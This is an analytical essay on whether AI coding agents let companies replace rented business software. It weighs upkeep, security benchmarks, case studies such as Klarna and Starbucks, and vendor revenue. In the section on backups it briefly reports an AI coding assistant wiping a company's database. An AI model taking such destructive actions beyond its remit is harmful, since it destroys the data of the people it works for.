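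Greater productivity doesn't necessarily weaken this objection. Suppose agents double an engineer's speed at everything. The internal tool now takes half as many hours, but the engineer could have done twice as much work on the company's product in each of those hours. Building the tool therefore displaces as much product work as before. The objection is weaker if the company can hire another good engineer for the same salary, or if its customers have little use for more features. It matters even less at the oven company, which doesn't sell software.

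In DevOps Paradox's *AI Changed the Build vs. Buy Math* (2026), the hosts disagree about a larger contract. Darin Pope describes a $3 million renewal that mainly bought support and the attention of specialists in the product, and warns that doing the work in-house could cost 10–50% more. Viktor Farcic replies that if dropping a vendor saves a couple of million dollars, doing so becomes part of the company's core business. They partly disagree about whether the company would save anything. If Pope's estimate is right, it would pay $300,000 to $1.5 million more, and Farcic's argument wouldn't apply. A saving of the size Farcic describes could pay for ten engineers, so the company wouldn't need to take anyone away from its own product.

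### Which software is worth building?

Most of these arguments depend on how much work the vendor does for all its customers at once. When a tax rule changes, a payroll vendor updates its product once for thousands of companies. A company with its own payroll program has to notice the change, interpret it and update the program itself. An agent can help with the code, but the company still pays for checking the result and for any mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer gives the same reason for doubting that companies will replace Workday, an HR product that keeps up with legal requirements.

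When every customer wants something different, customers can share less of the same software. A vendor of planning software may have to offer hundreds of settings so that each customer can use twenty of them, and the software may still fit badly. *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, reports that the technology chiefs IDC spoke to aren't considering building their own core accounting or HR systems, but might build tools for areas such as logistics planning and pay reviews. IDC concludes that companies are gradually moving from buying to building where needs vary widely and the law is simple.

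Klotz reaches similar conclusions by sorting business software by its complexity, specialisation and the regulations it must meet. He recommends buying core banking systems, other complex systems of record, and HR systems in regulated industries. He favours building software that sets a company apart and simple utilities such as basic reports and internal workflows.

The recommendation on utilities is too broad because the classification leaves out price. Simple products are cheap to build, but competition often makes them cheap to rent too. A basic project board for 50 people costs about $130 a seat in Cornelißen's comparison, a tenth of what the oven company pays for customer records. Building one makes sense for a company that either needs only a few functions and expects almost no upkeep, or has far more than 50 users.

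A better candidate is a simple product with a large bill. Fivetran's status page was one, since the vendor charged for each of the 26,000 subscribers even though emailing them cost very little. Per-seat pricing can also make simple uses expensive. A company might pay $1,333 a year for someone who looks up a phone number in the customer records twice a month.

Large savings can justify building more complicated software. According to Warner, an engineering director at NRC Health, two engineers took 90 days to replace a survey platform that supported 30–40% of the company's revenue, and saved $500,000 in vendor costs. At $200,000 a year each, their time cost about $100,000. The work didn't distract them from the company's own product, because the platform was part of it.

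Regulation is a weaker guide than these categories suggest. Activant Capital, an investment firm, had expected health insurers to be among the last companies to give up a vendor's compliance work and build their own software, but it reports that one has chosen to do so. A large insurer may already employ the lawyers and security staff that a small company would have to hire, though a single decision doesn't show that building was cheaper.

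Building the same product can therefore cost less than buying it for one company and more for another, depending on their size and skill. Klotz says a company below some minimum level of in-house ability shouldn't build, however good the other figures look. In the formula, such a company would have higher upkeep and larger expected losses, and it might not be able to estimate either.

A company can also replace only part of a product. The oven company could keep five seats for the managers who need the full customer-records system and build a simple lookup and visit-planning tool for the other 25 people. It would avoid paying about $33,000 a year for seats and leave the authoritative records with the vendor. But the new tool would need access to those records, and the vendor sets the price of that access. PYMNTS reports that ServiceNow, SAP and Workday have already begun to meter outside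 AI agents' access to customer data.

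## What has to be looked after once a company runs its own software?

Upkeep and expected losses can decide whether building costs less than buying, and both depend on how well someone does the work the vendor used to do. If the oven company cancels its customer-records subscription, it has to fix faults, update components, keep backups and help salespeople who can't log in. As a customer, it already had some duties, such as deciding which salesperson could see which customers, though the vendor enforced those rules.

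Neglect often has no visible effect at first. Staff notice a broken form within minutes, but if the nightly backup stops working in March, they may not find out until they need to restore data in November.

| Duty | How a failure shows | What an agent can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults | An error message, or a sales total that is slightly wrong | Read the logs, look for the cause, write and test a fix | Notice the wrong total, approve the fix |
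| Updating components | No sign until an attacker uses a known flaw | Install new versions and run the tests | Decide which updates can't wait |
| Access control | A former employee can still log in | Write the rules and test them for each kind of user | Say who may see what |
| Backups | Records vanish and the last good copy is months old | Schedule copies and practise restoring them | Keep one copy out of the agent's reach |
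| Audit trail | Nobody can tell who approved a discount | Record every change | Decide what to keep, and for how long |
| Legal changes | A complaint or a letter from a regulator | Watch for announcements and draft the change | Interpret the rule and answer for the result |
| Support | Salespeople go back to spreadsheets | Answer questions about how to use the system | Be available when it is down |
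| Knowledge of the system | A small change takes weeks after the builder leaves | Read the code and explain it | Write down the reasons behind the rules |

Agents are less reliable at diagnosing a live system than readers might conclude from the first row. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of IT outages and score zero on an incident if they miss any cause. The best model in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 46.7%. Newer models may do better, but some causes lie outside the code. In one incident, somebody had taken servers offline for maintenance.

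Updates are easier to hand over to an agent, partly because few of them are urgent. Security researchers and companies registered more than 40,000 software flaws in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use grew by about 400 that year. An agent could check the application's components against that list every morning.

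The company needs backups that its AI agent can't change or delete, because an agent that can change live records can usually delete them too. Lawfare mentions an AI coding assistant that wiped a company's database.

Legal duties depend partly on who uses the software. Lawfare notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software products to follow secure-by-design principles. A tool that only the oven company's salespeople use probably isn't such a product, but it might become one if the company sold it to other dealers. IBRS's *Stop with the SaaSpocalypse Nonsense Already! Get Real About Vibe-Coding* warns that financial firms in Australia may break governance rules by using vibe-coding tools, even if the finished application would pass an audit.

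IBRS, an advisory firm, also argues that vibe-coded applications are hard to maintain after the person who prompted them leaves, even though they are thoroughly documented, but it gives no measurements. An agent can explain the code to a successor, and keeping the builder's conversations with the agent would be an easy way to preserve some of the reasons the code was written as it was.

### Does agent-written code get harder to change?

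Several of these duties involve changing the code, so they take more work if it deteriorates. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In this study, mentioned earlier, the gain in speed had disappeared by the third month, but the effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%. Complexity, a score that goes up with the number of branches a reader has to follow, rose by 42%.

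Much of this happened because the projects had more code. In a separate analysis that held project size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%.

He et al. estimate that complex code slows later work, but that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and used it less.

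In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used nearly the same method to study autonomous agents. Most of the projects they studied adopted agents in spring and summer 2025. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, commits rose by 36%, warnings by 18% and complexity by 35%. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, commits barely changed, but complexity rose by 43%. The 43% figure is uncertain because complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents.

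Warnings and complexity scores are indirect evidence of what the oven company needs to know, which is whether the next change will work. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed functions from real projects, had agents write them again, and kept the versions that passed the original tests. They then gave an agent the same follow-on task twice, starting once from the agent-written version and once from the human original.

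Agents succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Most standard complexity scores didn't predict where the agents would fail. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted failures better. The four models tested included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are now old.

A more recent experiment is more encouraging. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. They succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own.

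But two thirds of the agents' own versions already failed a test from an earlier change. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task by accident. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

This conflicts with the result from Patel and colleagues, whose agent-written code had also passed its tests. Better models or more thorough tests might explain the difference. Either way, the oven company should keep the tests from every earlier change and have the agent run all of them before each release. This protects only the rules that have a test. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the agents never saw the tests they were failing.

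Longer sequences are still hard for much newer models. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them, in 196 stages altogether. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test for that stage and all earlier stages. None of the 15 models they tested completed a whole program, and the best, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists scores for later models, and GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on this measure, at 16.3%.

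The scoring is harsh because one special case missed in the second stage can also make every later stage fail. In 74% of stages, Opus 5.5 passed the tests of the main functions that the instructions described explicitly. Real users would also report some of the failures, giving the agent a chance to correct them.

The code itself deteriorated in 77% of Orlanski and colleagues' runs, with more of its complexity concentrated in a few complicated functions. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. The average cost of a stage also more than doubled between the start and the end of a program. This hardly affects the budget, because even GPT-6 Astra's stages cost less than $4 each on average, and finding the failures would cost the oven company far more.

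### Code that works but isn't secure

Salespeople will complain about a broken form, but they have no reason to notice a security flaw that lets a stranger read the customer list. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents produce code that both works and is secure. It used 450 tasks made from 150 real security flaws. In each task, an agent rewrote the part of a program that had contained the flaw, working from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded.

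Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. Wu and colleagues reran four other models with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

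Wu and colleagues picked places where developers had already made a security mistake, and favoured difficult ones, so their result doesn't show that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

For a customer-records system, the pattern of failures is more worrying than the average. Agents did best at preventing memory errors, which careful programmers avoid by habit. They did worst when security depended on a rule that the description left out. For example, an agent can't work out from the code alone that service engineers mustn't see what a customer paid. Across six models, 18% of attempts at access-control tasks produced code that worked and was secure. For tasks about withholding private information, the figure was 0.7%, and the reminder hardly helped.

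In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live web applications, chosen at random from those in a collection of 9,041 public projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They found at least one security flaw in 91% of the applications, and rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical. Access control was faulty in 64% of the applications, security logging in 28.5%, and the handling of outside components and secrets in 28%.

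Deng and colleagues didn't run the same audit on human-written applications, so it's unknown how much of what they found is due to AI. The audit is also better evidence about hurried projects than careful ones, because half of the projects in the full collection took about eight days or less from start to finish. Fivetran's engineers, by contrast, spent 587 hours preparing their working status page for customers.

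More than half of the flaws arose because the agent left out security rules that nobody had stated. Others came from unfinished work. One application logged people in without checking their passwords, because the agent had left a note to add the check later and nobody added it. Another application saved its backups inside the project folder, and the owner then published the folder on GitHub.

Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of these situations and had agents redo the work. With the standard set-up, the flaw came back in 26% of runs. Telling the agents that the result should be ready for production cut this to 11%, and giving them a set of security instructions cut it to 12%. Switching from a mid-range model to a stronger one made almost no difference.

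Detailed technical instructions raised the figure to 46%, apparently because agents followed them literally and used less judgement. The oven company's manager may therefore get safer code by asking for production quality than by dictating a design they don't fully understand.

### When staff build without telling anyone

The IT department can't check an application it doesn't know about. In May 2026, the security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that staff often publish such apps without company oversight. Some of the platforms made new apps public by default, and search engines had listed many of the apps.

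Red Access is paid to investigate unauthorised AI use, so it benefits from alarming totals. But Axios confirmed several cases itself. One app contained a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, another listed a health company's active clinical trials in the UK, and a third held a cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Some of the apps went offline after Red Access and Axios began asking questions.

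Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether to make an app public and that public apps are designed to be open to anyone. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. These replies are partly reasonable, since nobody had to break into anything, but they do little to help the cabinet supplier's customers.

Private settings wouldn't have prevented every exposure. Deng and colleagues found that faulty access rules on a healthcare provider's live platform exposed a large amount of customer information. A separate flaw would have let an attacker take full control of the server.

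Companies had a similar problem when staff began subscribing to SaaS products on their own, and many responded with lists of approved products and security reviews. The same approach can work here, but it takes time. If the oven company's staff build 20 small tools, and somebody spends four hours checking each one and another hour rechecking it every quarter, the checks take 160 hours in the first year. At $100 an hour, they cost $16,000, or 40% of the company's $40,000 subscription, not including the upkeep of the tools.

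Requiring full approval for everything would cost even more and might encourage people to hide what they build. A better option is probably a shared place to publish tools, with the company's own login, automatic backups and logs, and settings that are private by default. The dashboard-sharing service at Lequin's employer is an example. With such a service, a reviewer would mostly need to ask what data each tool uses.

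### Is rented software any safer?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) currently considers AI-built software an "intolerable risk" for many organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*. But the NCSC also notes that SaaS still has problems with access controls, wrong settings and outside suppliers. A breach at one vendor can expose thousands of customers, and an outage can stop all of them working until the vendor fixes it.

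However, a vendor usually has security staff, and the oven company may have none. A fair comparison would need breach rates for rented and home-built applications that hold similar data, which neither the NCSC nor Deng and colleagues provide.

The NCSC suggests that AI-built software could eventually become safer than today's SaaS if companies ran it on platforms that strictly limit what any program can do. These limits would still work even if the coding agent made a mistake, which is an advantage over relying on better code.

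Agents can also find flaws. Deng and colleagues' AI auditors reported 2,125 possible flaws in the 200 applications, not counting duplicates. Another agent checked these and kept 1,287, and human experts confirmed 92% of those. The first round of audits averaged 39 minutes of computing time per application. A company could run a similar audit before each release, as New Zealand's NCSC recommends in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.

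It makes sense to audit code with a different model from the one that wrote it. In Wu and colleagues' tests of six models, at least one model produced working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, while the best single model did so for 25%, so the models don't all fail on the same tasks. But according to Digital Watch, the British NCSC warns that finding flaws can leave an organisation worse off if nobody has time to sort and fix them. Attackers can also use agents to look for flaws, and an application on the open web is more exposed to them than one that only staff can reach.

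### How much care does an application need?

Many internal tools hold nothing worth stealing, and staff could manage without them for a day. Looking after them as carefully as a payroll system would waste most of the money saved by building them in-house. How much care a tool needs depends more on the damage a failure could do than on the program's size, because a page of code can expose an entire customer list.

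| Worst likely result | Example at the oven company | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mild annoyance | A calculator that uses the public catalogue to suggest an oven size | A named owner and private settings |
| A day of lost work | A rota for the service vans, without customer details | Also backups, tests and a second person who can maintain it |
| Exposed or lost customer data | The customer-records system | Also access tests for each job, a log of changes, prompt security updates and a review by someone other than the builder |
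| Stolen money, broken laws or danger to people | Payroll, payments, or remote control of customers' ovens | Keep the vendor, or employ the specialists that a vendor would |

A tool can move down this table without looking any different. If someone adds customers' phone numbers to the van rota, the rota needs the same protection as the customer records. So whoever keeps the list of tools has to recheck from time to time what data each one holds and which other systems it can reach.

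The bottom row overlaps with the vendors that the NCSC expects to be hardest to replace. According to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, these include vendors whose service has become critical to a business and those that meet regulatory requirements on its behalf. The NCSC expects any wider disruption of SaaS to take several years.

The oven company's full customer-records system belongs in the third row. With 30 seats and five years of use, building it saves money only if upkeep takes less than about five hours of an engineer's time a week. Those hours would have to cover updates, access tests, practice restores and security reviews, as well as ordinary faults and requests. If the company instead keeps the records with the vendor and builds just a read-only lookup tool, a mistake in the tool could still expose phone numbers but couldn't destroy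 the records.

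## Are companies replacing purchased software?

Some smaller companies are replacing their business applications, but the largest aren't hurrying to, according to The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce*. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, five companies with 20 to 70 staff ended contracts with Salesforce or HubSpot, which both sell customer-records software, within six months and cut their software costs by 40% to 80%. LeadDev's *Developers on the frontline of the SaaS replacement wave* (2026) and Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describe other cases.

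| Company | What it gave up | What it uses now | Claimed saving | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management, a property manager with 55 staff | Salesforce, and property software from Entrata and Yardi | Its own application, built with Replit and Claude Code | About $100,000 a year | Dave Codrea, a partner |
| Atonom, a startup with 45 staff | Salesforce, at $40,000 a year | Its own customer-records system, built with Lovable | $38,800 a year, expected | Gabe Larsen, chief revenue officer |
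| Seattle Seawolves, a rugby club with 70 staff | Salesforce, and the AXS ticketing system | Its own replacements, built with Claude Code in four months | About $100,000 | Adrian Balfour, the owner |
| 6AM City, a media publisher | Its customer-records product | Its own AI-powered version | About $100,000 a month | The company |
| Curative, a health insurer | Salesforce, at $600,000 a year | Its own customer-records system, built in two months | $600,000 a year, before the cost of the new system | Fred Turner, the founder |

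The companies themselves supplied all the figures. Atonom sells AI agents, so a story about replacing Salesforce with AI is good advertising for it. Lovable and Replit publish some of these stories to sell their own tools, and they have little reason to publish one about a customer whose replacement failed.

Greenleaf went back to Google spreadsheets after Salesforce and only later built its own software. *Greenleaf Replaces Salesforce with Custom CRM Built in 25 Hours*, a Replit customer story, reports that the spreadsheets annoyed the staff. (CRM, or customer relationship management, software stores customer records.) Codrea found Salesforce too complex for a firm that mainly needed to know whom it had spoken to. The spreadsheets alone would have saved the Salesforce fee, so AI didn't cause the cancellation, although it may have kept Greenleaf from returning to Salesforce. The new application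 costs about $300 a month to run, but half of an engineer's time would cancel the saving.

6AM City's estimate comes to $1.2 million a year, which would cover Salesforce seats for 750 to 900 people at Atonom's old price. It therefore probably includes more than seats, perhaps charges based on the number of contacts, or staff time.

Curative is taking the most risk. Its new system holds members' records, so the company still has to comply with US health-privacy law, produce an audit trail on demand and pay for any breach. Activant Capital's *So You Vibecoded Salesforce. Now What?* (2026) noted in September that the system had not yet gone through a real audit. Turner nevertheless plans to cut 80% of the company's SaaS spending this year.

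### What Klarna replaced, and with what

Klarna, a payments company, is the best-known case. In December 2024, *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI* (Mitchell, 2024) reported that Klarna had confirmed it no longer used Workday or Salesforce's customer-records products. It had moved its HR work to Deel, another vendor, and was handling customer records with a mix of other vendors' tools and its own. It also kept Slack, Salesforce's chat product. Some publications had wrongly concluded that AI had replaced Salesforce and Workday after Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2024 that the company was dropping them.

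Siemiatkowski later said that Klarna had wanted to bring scattered data together, and that dropping many SaaS products was a "side consequence" of this. CX Today's *Klarna CEO tremendously embarrassed by Salesforce fallout explains what really happened* quotes him denying that a language model had replaced those products. Klarna instead built internal systems using Neo4j, a graph database, which stores records and the links between them.

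In Runtime's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS*, Emil Eifrem, who runs the company that sells Neo4j, said that Klarna moved data from its many SaaS products into graph databases. Klarna then used language models to build an application that answers employees' questions about the data in ordinary language.

Klarna switched to another vendor's HR system and moved its data into databases it controls. The part most clearly built with AI was a tool for searching that data. Klarna didn't name the products that replaced Salesforce, so outsiders can't tell how much of Salesforce's work Klarna's own software now does. The switch also happened in 2024, before the agents that made the Greenleaf and Curative projects possible, so it's weak evidence about what those agents can replace.

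Siemiatkowski considers the cost of moving data one of the main obstacles to leaving a vendor. Felix Godbout, an infrastructure consultant, told LeadDev that moving the data is often harder than building the replacement. Forms and automated steps in a company's other systems may also depend on the old product, and any that the company forgets to recreate will stop working.

### Have large companies replaced their core systems?

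Starbucks plans to replace some purchased software with its own. *Starbucks taps AI to cut reliance on Microsoft, IBM software* (Sirtori and Ford, 2026) describes an internal presentation about building replacements for two products, a Microsoft inventory system and IBM software for managing maintenance. If tests go well, some of the new software could be in use by the end of 2027. Replacing the inventory system would be a substantial change because shops and suppliers rely on its records being accurate.

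So far, the savings are small. Starbucks spends about $400 million a year on software and was on track to cut about $10 million, or 2.5%, in the year to September 2026. Since the new tools were still in development, most of the cut must have come from something else. Starbucks had been working for several years on a replacement for Oracle's checkout system, so its interest in building software isn't entirely due to agents.

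Other large companies are keeping their main systems. *Big Companies Stick With Core Software Despite AI Threat* (Don't Do It Yourself, 2026) reports that FedEx isn't currently looking to remove software. The accounting and consulting firm EY is keeping SAP, which runs its core business processes, but has used coding agents to add features that would otherwise have required an expensive upgrade. Mike Kempe, chief information officer of the accounting firm Grant Thornton, said such systems are very hard to build with AI because they handle many countries' rules and languages.

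Cisco replaced a non-core tool for making presentations with its own AI agent, saving nearly $5 million a year in licence fees. It is now looking at vendors that charge it $50 million to $200 million a year.

Sanofi, a drug company with about 75,000 employees, is cutting its use of ServiceNow, which manages IT requests and other internal work, by 80%, according to PYMNTS. Sanofi would still be a ServiceNow customer, but agents it built with Claude Code and Cursor will take over most of the work. It aims to save at least $10 million a year.

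None of these large companies has finished replacing a system of record with its own software. Klarna comes closest, depending on how much of its customer-records work it now does in-house.

Companies that went back to purchased software would be harder to find than companies that cancelled it, since neither they nor the seller of their coding tool would want to publicise the return. Most of the replacements are also less than a year old, so the companies have had little time to regret them. Starbucks recently dropped an AI system for counting stock in its shops, which shows that it will abandon an AI tool that disappoints it, but the shops went back to counting by hand rather than to a vendor's product.

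A company that cancels a subscription hasn't always built a replacement, either. Oleksii Antypov, founder of a Berlin security startup, told LeadDev that he had replaced about ten SaaS products with free open-source programs running on his own servers. Looking after them takes about a day a month. He leaves maintenance of the code to the programs' developers because doing it himself would cost too much. AI can also lead companies to buy more software. One consultancy's client did so because AI made new products easier to set up.

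### Surveys of companies that build

Retool (2026) announced that 35% of enterprises had already replaced at least one SaaS tool with custom software, and PYMNTS and others repeated the figure. Retool sells a platform for building internal software. In late 2025, it surveyed 817 of its customers and other people who build such software, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for enterprises in general.

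The 35% is also a share of respondents, so two colleagues could both report the same replacement. *The build vs. buy shift* (McKeon), Retool's fuller account, reports that these respondents had replaced "functionality" of at least one tool. A company that builds its own sales chart but keeps paying for Salesforce could fit that description.

Retool's own examples are of this limited kind. Harmonic, which runs a platform for finding startups, rebuilt a product that cost $20,000 a year. It now has 33 internal applications, which connect to Salesforce and Slack, products it still uses. ClickUp, which sells productivity software, cut $200,000 a year in automation subscriptions with six new tools that connect to Salesforce and Zendesk. Both companies replaced products that supplemented a system of record but kept the system itself. Harmonic also built its replacement in Retool, so it still relies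 on a vendor for that function.

It is unclear how much coding agents contributed. Among respondents whose AI-built software was in use at work, 72% had AI write separate pieces of code and only 31% had it generate complete applications. Both figures may be higher now because agents have improved a lot since late 2025.

McKinsey's survey is better evidence because it wasn't limited to one vendor's customers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents said their organisation had turned down at least one software purchase, whether of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents meant it could make its own. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and had 1,719 participants. The share ranged from 41% in technology to 17% in the public and social sector, although some industries had only 40 to 50 respondents.

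This question is about purchases that companies avoided. Avoiding a purchase is easier than canceling an existing subscription because there is no old data to move and no staff to retrain. A large company counts if it built even one small feature, so the figure could be accurate even if the effect on software spending is tiny. But a list of cancellations would not include avoided purchases, so the named cases probably understate how often companies build instead of buying.

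EY (2026) found that 76% of senior leaders at organisations investing in AI thought off-the-shelf software was no longer good enough. This figure measures dissatisfaction with purchased software rather than how many organisations have replaced it, and EY itself still runs commercial software from SAP.

### What spending records show

Spending records avoid the bias that comes from asking people about software they are proud of having built. In *Is AI Replacing SaaS?*, Liu used company purchase records collected by YipitData to compare early adopters of AI with other companies. Early adopters were companies that ranked in the top 50 by the share of their software budget spent on AI in December 2024 and at least doubled their AI spending over the next year. Only 37 of more than 900 mid-sized companies and 18 of more than 350 large ones met both conditions.

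During 2025, the share of the software budget that went to three project-management vendors, Asana, Atlassian and monday.com, fell by about 50% among the mid-sized early adopters and by about 20% at other mid-sized companies. One would expect this pattern if companies were building their own project boards, which are among the easier products to copy.

However, a product category's share of the software budget can fall even if no customer cancels a product. The early adopters increased their AI spending by more than 300%, and that spending is part of the software budget. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on software, with $10,000 for project management, $20,000 for AI and $70,000 for everything else. If its AI spending rises to $80,000 and nothing else changes, its software budget grows to $160,000. The share for project management then falls from 10% to 6.25%, a drop of more than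 a third, although the vendors receive as much as before.

This can't explain everything, because Liu also found that these companies spent fewer dollars on the three vendors. But purchase records don't show why a company paid less. The companies might have built a replacement, moved to a cheaper rival, negotiated a discount or employed fewer people. With 37 companies, a few large cuts could also move the average considerably.

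By contrast, the large early adopters spent more on project management than other large companies. Liu suggests that using AI widely gives a big organisation more work to coordinate. With only 18 companies, the difference could also be due to other things those companies were doing in 2025.

The mid-sized early adopters also didn't cut back on other products that investors considered vulnerable. They gave a growing share of their budgets to customer-support software, while other mid-sized companies reduced that share. Spending on sales and marketing software followed similar trends in both groups. If AI-heavy companies were broadly replacing the software they rent, the cuts should appear in more categories than project management. However, the data ends in December 2025, before most of the replacements described above.

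Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for more than 50,000 businesses, has newer data. *The death of SaaS has been greatly exaggerated* (Kharazian, 2026) analysed contracts with more than 200 vendors, including Salesforce, Atlassian and HubSpot. Per-seat fees accounted for 65–75% of spending, flat subscriptions for 20–30%, and usage-based charges for 4–6%. These shares had barely changed in 12 months.

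That finding shows how vendors charge, not how many customers they have. If half of Salesforce's customers cancelled and the rest kept paying by the seat, its seat-based share would stay the same. Kharazian's title is therefore broader than the data supports, though the data does contradict the claim that seat pricing is already collapsing. By the end of 2025, 79 of 500 software companies in one count had added usage fees, according to The Information, but Kharazian's figures suggest that customers weren't yet spending much on them.

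Other Ramp data does show customers switching, but to other vendors. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026 and gives the share of buyers in each category who pay for a typical product.

| Type of software | Change for newer, mostly AI-based products | Change for established products | Established vendors' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales execution | +5.3 points | −0.3 points | More than 70% |
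| Business intelligence | +5 points | −1.3 points | Almost 83% |
| Product analytics | +17 points | −4.5 points | More than 70% |

Established vendors are losing some ground, especially in product analytics, which tracks how people use a website or app. But Ramp calculates these percentages only among companies that buy a product in the category, so a company that builds its own analytics and stops buying drops out of them. The table is therefore good evidence of competition between vendors, but it provides almost no evidence about whether companies are replacing purchased software with their own.

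### The share-price fall of February 2026

On 2 February, Anthropic announced a plug-in that helped its Claude Cowork product with legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. Technology shares lost $285 billion in value in 24 hours, with software companies among the worst hit, and kept falling for weeks. By late March, software shares had recovered some of their losses and were about 8% below their end-of-January level, according to Kahn.

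The plug-in reviewed contracts rather than building software, so it raised the fear that an AI agent would do a product's job at least as much as the fear that customers would write their own software. The fall in share prices wasn't a reaction to customers leaving, and software shares were already weak before the plug-in came out. Fortune reported in a 28 January headline that ServiceNow's shares had fallen despite better-than-expected results.

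Share prices depend on profits many years away, so they can fall a long way before any customer cancels. A standard simplified formula for the value of a company is

$$V=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

where $D$ is the cash it will pay shareholders next year, $r$ is the yearly return they require and $g$ is the rate at which the payments grow. If $r$ is 10% and $g$ is 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 5%, it is worth 20 times, which is a fall of 20%. A small change in what investors expect for the 2030s is therefore enough to explain a large fall in 2026, and the fall says little about whether they are right.

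Software shares recovered only partly. In April, The Information's *Agent Toll Gates Software Companies Ponder How to Respond to AI Risks* (2026) reported that shares in nearly every major software company had fallen heavily since January. When news of the Starbucks project came out in July, IBM's shares fell by 4% and Microsoft's by about 1.5% before the market opened. The market value each company lost was far more than Starbucks could have been paying it.

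Investors and journalists often cite a Gartner estimate when discussing whether companies are replacing purchased software. Gartner (2026) estimated that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications, or roughly 20% of all SaaS spending, would be exposed to "agentic arbitrage" by 2030. Gartner defines this as agents completing tasks across several systems, so that people need to open fewer products themselves. PYMNTS put the figure directly after the five small companies that built their own software, but it doesn't measure that kind of replacement.

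Sanofi's plan for ServiceNow fits that definition, but Greenleaf's new customer-records system doesn't. Gartner expects much of the money to go to other software vendors, both old and new, that sell such agents. Because Gartner says "up to" and "exposed", its figure is an estimate of spending at risk, not a forecast of what vendors will lose.

### What the vendors report

If many customers were leaving, vendors' sales should eventually show it. In most of the named cases, the customer left Salesforce, but Salesforce's revenue still rose by 13% to $11.63 billion in the quarter to 31 October 2026, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

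Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports that $470 million of that growth came from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought. Without it, revenue would have grown by 8–9%. Salesforce forecast growth of 8–10% for the next quarter, less than analysts had expected, and its shares fell by more than 10%.

Losing five small customers would not noticeably change Salesforce's revenue. Even Curative's $600,000 is about 0.001% of the company's expected revenue for the year, so 1,000 cancellations of that size would reduce it by little more than 1%. Slower growth could come from customers building their own software, but also from competition, smaller workforces or the difficulty of growing quickly at that size.

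Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, called its seats "durable" and said the company had extended contracts across all types of customer. Contracted future revenue is a partial check on this. Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) puts it at $65.3 billion, up 10%. Of that, $33.6 billion is due within 12 months, up 14%, so the remaining $31.7 billion grew by only about 6%. If customers were signing much longer contracts, the revenue due later should be growing faster than the revenue due within 12 months. The timing of a few very large renewals could have distorted this comparison, but the figures give Benioff's claim little support.

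ServiceNow reported a renewal rate of 97% for the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS. That is strong evidence against a rush of complete cancellations, but weaker evidence about whether customers are buying less, because a renewal for fewer seats may still count, depending on how the vendor calculates the rate. The combined revenue of Asana, Atlassian and monday.com was 22% higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, as Liu notes, even though some mid-sized companies were cutting back.

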